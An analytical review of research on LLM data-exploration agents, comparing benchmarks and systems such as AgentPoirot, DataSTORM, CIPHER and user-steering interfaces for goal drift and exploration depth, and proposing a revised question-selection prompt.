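Both agents have a coverage of 100%, even though one of them concentrated on resolution times. Entropy alone is just as incomplete, because it ignores fields the agent never read. An agent that read only two of the 5,832 fields in the company database, equally often, would also have an entropy of 1.0.

Runs with moderate coverage and entropy tended to score best, most clearly on the hospital data. Claude and GPT models explored this way fairly consistently. Qwen and Gemini models tended to read few fields without focusing on any of them.

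This is only a correlation. A strong model may read the right fields because it has diagnosed the patient. In that case, pushing a weaker model toward the same balance wouldn't help much. The measures are also of little use on small tables. Liu, Yu and colleagues left GLOBEM out of this analysis because nearly every model read nearly every field, and the same would happen with the help desk's four columns.

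Over a run, accuracy rose slowly, then quickly, then leveled off. The quick rise started later in several of the models with the best final scores, including Claude and DeepSeek. Measured against the amount of text the model had processed, accuracy stayed flat for a long time and then rose sharply. Early queries returned a lot of general information, while the best late queries tested a specific idea and often returned little more than a yes or no.

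In one run, Claude 4.5 Sonnet first looked up a patient's age and sex. More than 40 turns later, it had learned that the patient had atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. It then queried how many of the patient's 18 hospital admissions recorded each of several stroke risk factors. The query returned just five numbers, including 18 admissions with high blood pressure and 17 with diabetes. The model concluded from these that the patient had a high risk of stroke and that doctors should consider drugs to prevent blood clots.

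The result means that an agent that stops too early misses the most valuable queries. It isn't a reason to skip the broad early queries, because the model could hardly have asked this question at the start. AgentPoirot's branches are only five questions long, although its tables are also far smaller than these databases.

### More thinking, memory notes and explicit questions

Liu, Yu and colleagues tried several changes to the agent, using the open model Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B. In one test, they had the model write more reasoning before each action. In another, they replaced the full history with the most recent turns and a note that the model could read and update. Accuracy changed as follows:

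| Setup | Turns on 10-K | 10-K, per-turn insights | 10-K, final report | MIMIC, per-turn insights | MIMIC, final report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.9 | 45.6% | 31.1% | 16.8% | 20.8% |
| More reasoning | 11.9 | 36.4% | 37.3% | 16.7% | 20.7% |
| Memory note | 18.3 | 37.3% | 25.2% | 15.6% | 14.3% |

With more reasoning, the model took fewer than half as many turns on the company data. Its per-turn insights covered fewer facts, but its final reports covered more, which is better for someone who reads only the report. So the model explored less but made better use of what it found. On the hospital data, the extra reasoning made almost no difference.

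The memory note lowered all four accuracy scores in the table, although it slightly improved both scores on GLOBEM. The model tended to read more data in each turn and, on the company data, stopped sooner. By contrast, a shorter memory helped in Kim and colleagues' search experiment, but that memory kept every passage the agent had found, while this note contained only what the model wrote down.

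More elaborate designs mostly did worse too. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested three models on each of the three databases, adding a planning step, a memory system or a team of agents. Planning helped in two of the nine cases, both on the company data. Memory and teams lowered the score in all nine. The researchers suggest that complex designs affect the model's confidence and can lead it to stop too early.

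Giving the agent the questions helped more than the other changes. When Liu, Yu and colleagues turned each checklist item into an explicit question, accuracy on the company data rose to 70.6%. Averaged over the three databases, it was 43.2%, compared with 32.6% for the original per-turn insights and 28.3% for the original reports. Evidently, the model could find many of the facts it had missed but had not searched for them.

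With the questions, accuracy fell slightly on GLOBEM and rose only to 27.1% on the hospital data. A poor choice of questions therefore can't be the main problem on the hospital data. Although the experts approved the hospital items, some look hard to recover from tables, such as whether surgeons had washed out a patient's pelvis during an operation. An explicit question also gives away part of the answer by naming what to look for.

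When Wang and colleagues gave recent models the question for each InsightBench insight, the models scored between 76 and 80 out of 100. AgentPoirot with GPT-5, which had to come up with its own questions, scored only 47% to 50% on InsightBench. The comparison is rough because the models and judges were different and Wang and colleagues used only insights they considered valid. But the gap is large enough to also suggest that choosing the question is often harder for these models than answering it.

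### Why more rounds may not help

Letting an agent ask more questions only helps with shallow exploration if the later answers are still correct. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *LongDS-Bench* that accuracy falls steeply over a long analysis. Their benchmark has 2,225 requests across 68 tasks, about 33 per task. The user supplies every request, so the benchmark tests whether an agent can keep track of an analysis, not whether it asks good questions.

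Many of the requests depend on much earlier ones. In a task about markets for Netflix, for example, request 24 concerns the current top markets but requires the scores from request 12 as they were before a later adjustment. On average, a request depends on results from about 11 requests earlier, more than twice the length of an AgentPoirot branch.

The best of five models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 48.5% of requests correctly. Accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenths of a task. Later requests were often harder because more of them involved undoing or combining earlier steps, so task length alone doesn't explain the fall. But 52% to 69% of each model's errors came from losing track of the analysis. The most common kind was an answer that was wrong only because an earlier result was wrong.

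The agents also took about four fewer steps per request near the end of a task than at the beginning. Some of this drop was efficient, since they could reuse tables they had already built. Xu and colleagues suspect that the agents also checked less and so left early mistakes uncorrected. Taking more steps didn't guarantee better answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took about 170 steps per task and scored 41.6%, while GPT-5.4 took about 69 and scored 43.5%.

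In another test, Xu and colleagues cleared the agent's saved variables partway through a task. This slightly helped agents that had been doing badly and substantially hurt those that had been doing well. AgentPoirot writes fresh code for each question, which should protect it from faulty variables, but it can still pass on a wrong answer as text. If a coding mistake made hardware incidents appear to fall, the next four questions could all be about a decline that never happened.

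### Depth that varies from run to run

An agent can also find a deep explanation in one run and miss it in the next. *Business Utility of Large Language Models as Exploratory Data Analysis Agents* (mid-2026) tests this on a simulated supply chain. Some suppliers deliver poor-quality batches of certain products, but no column records quality. The agent has to work backward from falling sales and changing store orders to identify the combinations of supplier and product responsible.

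The score is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of correct combinations the agent named by the number of combinations in either its answer or the true list. If there are four bad combinations and the agent names three of them plus two that aren't bad, it scores 3/6, or 0.5.

The researchers ran 15 model configurations five times under each of four conditions, for 300 runs:

| Condition | Mean score | Mean time per run |
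|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.409 | 775 seconds |
| Extra summary tables | 0.397 | 651 seconds |
| Clearer prompt | 0.394 | 751 seconds |
| Weaker signal | 0.225 | 958 seconds |

The clearer prompt didn't raise the average score, so vague wording wasn't the main problem here. With the weaker signal, the score fell by almost half even though the agents worked longer on average, so they evidently didn't fail because they gave up sooner. The researchers also changed the simulation's setup in that condition, so the weaker signal may not account for the whole drop.

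GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort was far ahead, averaging 0.875. At low effort, it averaged 0.373. But more effort didn't help every model. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 0.460 at low effort to 0.343 at high effort.

To account for inconsistency, the study multiplies the mean score by a penalty:

$$\text{business utility} = \text{mean} \times e^{-2.25\,CV^{0.88}}$$

The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean. An agent with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25 has a CV of 0.5, which reduces its utility to about 0.15. This severe penalty uses constants from research on how people feel about losing money, so the exact values are somewhat arbitrary. GPT-5.4 at its highest effort still had a utility of 0.695 after the penalty, while the average across all configurations fell from 0.356 to 0.151.

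Several configurations scored perfectly in some runs, so the data contained the answer. According to the paper, repeated runs under the same conditions often split between productive and unproductive lines of reasoning.

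## Ways to keep the questions tied to the goal

AgentPoirot's prompts already contain the user's goal, so repeating it is unlikely to stop the drift. Firmer wording might help, as it did with the trading agents, but few managers will write a request that forbids pursuing anything else. Researchers have instead tried giving the model more information when it writes questions, choosing among whole plans, and letting the user pick the direction.

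### A store of findings and a working thesis

DataSTORM, the agent that Liu and colleagues built for large databases, explores in rounds called layers. On InsightBench it had up to five layers, with two questions in the first and five in each of the rest. Each layer has the same steps:

1. A planner, which is a call to a model, writes questions in plain language. After the first layer, its prompt contains the user's topic, a description of the database and a store of findings from the whole run, called the insight bank. The planner must not ask about anything the bank already covers, and it may ask fewer questions than the limit.
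2. A separate executor answers each question. It looks through the tables, writes a database query and revises it, for up to 15 turns. The planner gets the answer without the trial and error behind it.
3. Another model call compares the queries and has the executor redo any that define the same thing differently.
4. The program adds summary statistics for every column in an answer, such as the most common values and the minimum, maximum, median and mean.
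5. A model merges the new findings into the insight bank. The bank has a maximum size, so strong new findings can push out weaker old ones.

After a set number of layers, a model uses the bank to write a thesis, a claim of at most ten words that the rest of the exploration is meant to develop. The planner's prompt then prioritizes questions that "help build, test, or refine this argument", but also allows questions that challenge the thesis. The agent revises the thesis at regular intervals.

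Suppose the planner asks for the number of hardware incidents in each month of the help-desk data. The answer includes a minimum of 12, a maximum of 36 and a mean of about 24, which shows a large swing even if the question wasn't about variation. In the next layer, the planner can combine this with a finding about staff from a different question. AgentPoirot can't combine findings this way because its follow-up prompt contains only the latest answer.

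The statistics can also distract the planner from the user's goal. A monthly breakdown of Dana's resolution times would show a maximum of 140 hours, and the planner might pursue that figure because it is instructed to find "surprising or meaningful insights". That instruction is similar to AgentPoirot's request for anything interesting.

Comparing the queries catches a kind of drift that nobody could spot by reading the questions, because a question can sound right while the code computes something slightly different. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, two queries support the same regional claim, but only one is restricted to Sudan. On ten topics, the comparison step raised a consistency score from 0.406 to 0.549. A score of 1 would mean that related queries always used equivalent definitions, so many mismatches evidently remained.

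### How much DataSTORM gains

Liu and colleagues ran DataSTORM and AgentPoirot on InsightBench, both with GPT-5:

| Score and judge | AgentPoirot | DataSTORM | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insights, GPT-4o | 47.1% | 61.9% | 14.8 |
| Insights, Qwen3-30B | 49.9% | 69.3% | 19.4 |
| Summary, GPT-4o | 46.6% | 52.5% | 5.9 |
| Summary, Qwen3-30B | 51.5% | 58.7% | 7.2 |

The 19.4% "relative improvement" in the paper's abstract is the gap in percentage points. The actual relative improvement is 19.4 / 49.9, or about 39%, so the abstract understates the result.

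It's hard to tell how much of the gain comes from better questions. DataSTORM could ask up to 22 questions per table, while AgentPoirot asks 15 by default, and extra findings can't lower the insight score. DataSTORM's executor also revises its queries, so it may answer more questions correctly.

The summary scores are better evidence that the questions stayed on topic, even though the gaps are smaller. AgentPoirot picks its final insights with the goal in the prompt, which can hide a branch that drifted. DataSTORM scored higher with both judges, although its summary prompt for InsightBench contains only the list of insights and nothing at that step removes irrelevant ones.

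Liu and colleagues removed DataSTORM's parts one at a time to find out which ones matter. They ran these tests on ten topics from a database of political violence and protest with more than 1.6 million rows, rather than on InsightBench. Each topic came with an article by experts at the organization that maintains the database. A model turned each article into a list of points that a good report should cover, then graded DataSTORM's report on each point. Another score measured how well the report followed the user's request, where 50 means it did so as well as the expert article.

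| Version of DataSTORM | Match with the expert's points | Following the request |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 62.3% | 51.8 |
| Without summary statistics | 56.9% | 51.4 |
| Without a thesis | 48.8% | 49.9 |

Removing the thesis lowered matching by 13.5 points, two and a half times as much as removing the statistics. But this test especially favors using a thesis, because many of the expert articles argue one. The article on Colombia, for example, argues that the president's peace policy reduced violence but let armed groups grow stronger. DataSTORM also uses the thesis to plan and write its final report, so removing it changes the writing as well as the questions.

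The score for following the request is closer to what a user with a fixed goal would care about, and the thesis raised it by only 1.9 points. With ten topics, that gain could easily be noise, but the result still suggests that the thesis didn't usually make the reports stray from the request.

### When the thesis departs from the goal

The agent writes the thesis itself and could choose one that doesn't answer the user's question. The thesis prompt includes the user's topic, but none of its rules requires the thesis to address the question. The prompt calls for a "bold, original argument" that takes a position and isn't obvious, as if for a magazine.

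The model might write "Hardware Trouble Is Growing, Not Spreading" or "The Help Desk Depends Too Heavily on Dana" from the help-desk findings (both theses are invented). The hardware thesis is better because the manager asked about categories, but the Dana thesis may suit the prompt more because it is bolder and probably less obvious.

If the agent adopted the Dana thesis after two layers, when it had asked seven questions, the thesis would shape the remaining fifteen. In AgentPoirot, a bad choice affects at most four questions. A working thesis keeps an agent on the same course for longer, even when that course is wrong.

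Revision could correct a bad thesis, but in practice the agent rarely changed direction. Of 40 revisions in the conflict-data runs, 34 sharpened the thesis, 3 changed its direction, 1 confirmed it, and 2 confirmed and sharpened it. Liu and colleagues also had a model compare the initial thesis with 342 pieces of evidence that the agent added later and used in its reports:

| Relation to the initial thesis | Pieces of evidence |
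|---|---|
| Supports it | 267 |
| Qualifies it | 59 |
| Mixed | 13 |
| Contradicts it | 3 |

The agent might collect only what fits its first idea. Liu and colleagues respond that 75 of the 342 pieces (21.9%) qualified the thesis, contradicted it or did some of both, which they say suggests that revising the thesis helps keep the agent from settling too early. This is fair evidence that the reports include caveats, but it doesn't show that revision is the reason, because they didn't compare the agent with a version that never revises its thesis.

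The 78% that supported the thesis isn't strong evidence of a problem either. The agent based each thesis on findings from the same data, so many of the theses were probably right. But the count covers only evidence that reached the final reports, and contradictory evidence may have been more likely to be dropped before then.

The main problem for goal drift is that the comparison was with the thesis, not the user's request. An agent could sharpen the Dana thesis several times, and find both support and caveats for it, without telling the manager anything about categories. A simple safeguard would be to require every thesis to be a possible answer to the user's question, and to recheck this at each revision. "The Help Desk Depends Too Heavily on Dana" would fail because it doesn't describe or explain an imbalance between categories.

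### Choosing among whole plans

An agent that writes several complete plans at the start could discard the irrelevant ones before running any analysis. *CIPHER* (Heuillet and Peddiraju, 2026) tests an agent that separates exploring from selecting in this way. A planner writes ten analysis plans before any code runs. The program then selects three or five of them and runs them in parallel, and a final model call combines the results.

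CIPHER therefore chooses between plans for a whole analysis, never between follow-up questions, and no finding can influence its choice. For the help desk, one plan might be to count the categories, plot them by month and compare the staff.

Heuillet and Peddiraju compared selecting plans at random with three more elaborate methods. Two used embeddings to pick plans that differed from one another. In the third, a model chose plans for their fit with the goal, their feasibility and their diversity. On InsightBench, the model's choices scored 0.04 points lower than random ones. Averaged across InsightBench and a benchmark of questions with one correct answer, they scored 0.12 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.37 to 0.63.

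This result is weak evidence against selecting by relevance, because the test left the selector little to correct. To help the agent, Heuillet and Peddiraju gave it the exploratory questions that come with each InsightBench table. One task, for example, lists two distributions and a correlation to analyze. Nearly any plan for such a task would be relevant, and a selector makes a difference only when some candidates are more relevant than others. AgentPoirot's candidates late in a branch probably vary more in relevance, though nobody has checked.

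Selecting for the goal also reduced variety in some conditions, although the prompt asked for diverse perspectives. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans from two different prompts and the selector kept three, a measure of variety fell from 0.131 to 0.088. With random selection, it stayed at about 0.13. The selector may have picked more plans from one prompt than the other.

Against AgentPoirot, CIPHER came out about even. The score here is the share of 428 gold insights that a judge, Claude Opus 4.6, accepted as found, averaged over three runs:

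| Model | AgentPoirot | CIPHER |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.05% (± 0.97) | 55.14% (± 2.00) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49.84% (± 1.89) | 48.60% (± 0.47) |

These percentages aren't comparable with DataSTORM's, because this judge marked each gold insight only yes or no. Any new selection method for AgentPoirot needs a comparison with random choice, which takes almost no compute.

*InsightChain* (2026) describes a system that explores the data broadly before picking hypotheses to test, so it can base its choice on some results. But the evaluation measures how well the final chart communicates a finding, so it doesn't show whether picking hypotheses later keeps an agent closer to the user's goal.

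### Letting the user steer

The help-desk manager could have rejected the question about Dana's holiday at a glance. Two recent systems let the user reject questions, each at a different point in the analysis.

The Intent Graph system of Yang, Barrett and colleagues starts by interpreting the user's question. In their example, an analyst with a table of 3,201 movies wants to know the main characteristics of successful ones. The system shows three interpretations side by side: which numerical factors are associated with success, how success differs between categories, and how it has changed over time. It gives them confidence scores of 94%, 38% and 22% respectively, but doesn't define "success" in any of them.

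A second graph links the possible meanings of "success" to columns. Box-office success is linked to production budget and worldwide gross. Critical success is linked only to rating columns, and the system warns that one of these, the IMDB rating, is an audience score used as a proxy for critics' judgment. The analyst then narrows the question one step at a time, and the interpretations she doesn't pursue stay on the screen.

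For the help desk, the manager would have to decide what "imbalance" means before any analysis begins. It could refer to the number of incidents, which is easy to count, or to staff workload, which is harder to measure. The closest column to workload is time to resolution, but an incident can wait for days while nobody works on it, so the graph should mark that column as a stand-in. Once the manager had picked the number of incidents, the agent could not switch to another meaning unnoticed.

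Yang, Barrett and colleagues describe a study with 10 to 12 practitioners, each in a 90-minute session with two 25-minute tasks. The software logs every move participants make, and they state their own question aloud before each task. Stating the question first would give researchers a record of the goal that the system hasn't influenced, which they need to measure drift. One weakness is that everyone works on the movie data first and a health survey second, so practice with the system could hide the difficulty of an unfamiliar subject.

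There are no results yet. The paper introduces the study as if it had taken place, but its limitations section says that analysts have not evaluated the system.

Zheng, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Drill-Down*, do have results. Their system shows a chart and recommends up to three ways to narrow the data further. The user can pick one, type a different request or go back to an earlier chart. For its more careful recommendations, the system scores each possible filter r, such as "assigned agent is Dana":

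$$\text{score}(r) = \text{new data covered by } r \times \sum_{f \in r} \alpha_f \log_2 |f|$$

Here f is a column that the filter uses, |f| is the number of distinct values in it, and α_f is its relevance to the user's intent, as judged by a language model.

Suppose the manager is looking at the 290 hardware incidents, coverage is the number of incidents a filter matches, and both filters below have a relevance of 1. The Dana filter matches 170 incidents in a staff column with 8 names, so it scores 170 × 3 = 510. The December filter matches 36 incidents in a column with 12 months, so it scores 36 × 3.58, or about 129. December would win only if the model judged dates about four times as relevant as staff. The formula favors large groups, so it would probably recommend Dana. This system only suggests filters, so the manager can ignore the recommendation.

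In the study, 20 people with data analysis experience spent 20 minutes with the full system and 20 minutes with a reduced version. The reduced version made basic recommendations but didn't track what users did, write insights or offer the scored recommendations. Each person explored a different dataset with each version, and the researchers balanced the order. Each dataset had 5,000 rows and 15 columns.

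| Measure (average per person) | Reduced version | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Insights | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| Steps explored | 3.0 | 4.0 |

The difference in insights was statistically significant, and participants rated their path through the data as more appropriate with the full system. They spent about the same time thinking in both conditions. In interviews, they said they still examined the data carefully before deciding where to go next.

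Zheng and colleagues sensibly counted only insights that participants had confirmed and written down themselves, but the full system also displayed ready-made insights, so its users had more to confirm. The rating of the path is the study's closest measure of relevance, but participants could easily tell which version had more features. We can conclude that the help was productive, but not that it kept people closer to a goal.

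Steering takes up the user's time. At 6.6 insights in 20 minutes, each insight took about three minutes of the user's attention, and the system took 45 seconds on average to respond when it ran on GPT-5. Users also have to check the insights, because 14% of those generated with GPT-5 contained hallucinations. AgentPoirot, by contrast, produces fifteen insights without needing the manager's attention while it runs.

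A manager who had to approve all 12 of AgentPoirot's selections, at a minute each, would spend 12 minutes, plus any waiting. That might be worthwhile for an important report, but people who approve things repeatedly tend to stop reading them. Yang, Barrett and colleagues suggest a less time-consuming kind of feedback for future work. The analyst would delete a path that seems irrelevant, and the system would rank similar options lower everywhere, so one deletion could remove a whole series of questions about Dana.

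### A revised selection prompt

Another way to save the user's time is to let the agent reject bad candidates itself and interrupt only when it runs out of good ones. AgentPoirot's selection prompt doesn't allow this, because the model must always pick something. The version below is an untested proposal. It adds the findings so far, requires a stated link between each candidate and the goal, and lets the model reject the whole list. Here it is filled in for the last round of the invented Dana branch:

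```
GOAL
Find imbalances in how incidents are spread across categories.

FINDINGS SO FAR (all branches)
- Hardware accounts for 290 of the 500 incidents.
- Hardware incidents rose from 12 in January to 36 in December.
  The other categories stayed flat.
- Dana handles 170 of the 290 hardware incidents.
- Dana's average time to resolution peaked at 140 hours in August.

CANDIDATES
A. What was the longest period in August when Dana received
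   no new incidents?
B. Which of Dana's August incidents took longest to resolve?
C. Did other staff also become slower in August?
D. How many hardware incidents did Dana receive in August?

INSTRUCTIONS
1. For each candidate, write two plausible answers. State what each
   answer would change in a report on the goal.
2. Reject a candidate if its answers would change nothing, or if the
   findings already answer it. Do not reject it only because its
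   wording resembles an earlier question.
3. From the remaining candidates, choose the one whose answer would
   change the report most. Return its letter and its link to the goal
   in one sentence.
4. If no candidate remains, return NONE and name the part of the goal
   that is still open. If no part is open, return COMPLETE.
```

Giving the model the findings instead of the list of previous questions lets it compare answers, not just wording. Using letters instead of a numeric index prevents confusion between counting from 0 and counting from 1.

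A careful model should return NONE here. Candidates A, B and C are about delays, and answering them would not change the number of incidents in each category or explain the rise. Candidate D is about hardware, but one person's figure for one month would add very little to the report. The part of the goal still unanswered is why only hardware incidents rose.

The program would then ask for new candidates based on the open part of the goal and all the findings, instead of only the latest answer. The model could now propose "What share of each staff member's incidents is hardware?" again, although the agent passed over it in the previous round. If the model rejected the new list too, the program could close the branch and give its remaining questions to another branch, or ask the manager what to pursue. Asking at that point would interrupt the manager once instead of twelve times.

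The prompt wouldn't have stopped the model from first turning to Dana, and probably shouldn't have, because asking who handles most hardware incidents could have helped explain the imbalance. But the model should have struggled to state a link for the next question, about Dana's speed.

Each addition could backfire:

- **Findings:** if an early finding is wrong, the model may reject the very question that would expose the mistake.
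- **Stated link:** models are good at writing plausible reasons. Requiring two possible answers makes a weak link easier for a developer to spot in the log, but it doesn't stop the model from inventing one.
- **Right to reject:** a model that rejects too readily would replace drift with shallow exploration. The controller for stalled searches made a similar mistake when it stopped an agent during a useful final check.

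The proposal would be fairly easy to test. On its default settings, AgentPoirot makes 1,200 selections across InsightBench's 100 tables. Researchers could save each list of candidate questions, then select from it using the original prompt, the revised prompt and random choice. People who don't know which method made each choice could then rate a sample for relevance to the goal. Testing every combination of the three additions would require eight versions of the prompt and would show which additions help.

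Replaying saved lists tests only one choice at a time, though. Letting the agent reject questions helps only if it then asks better ones, so testing this would require complete runs. The revised prompt would have to make the later questions in each branch more relevant without reducing the number of gold insights the agent finds.
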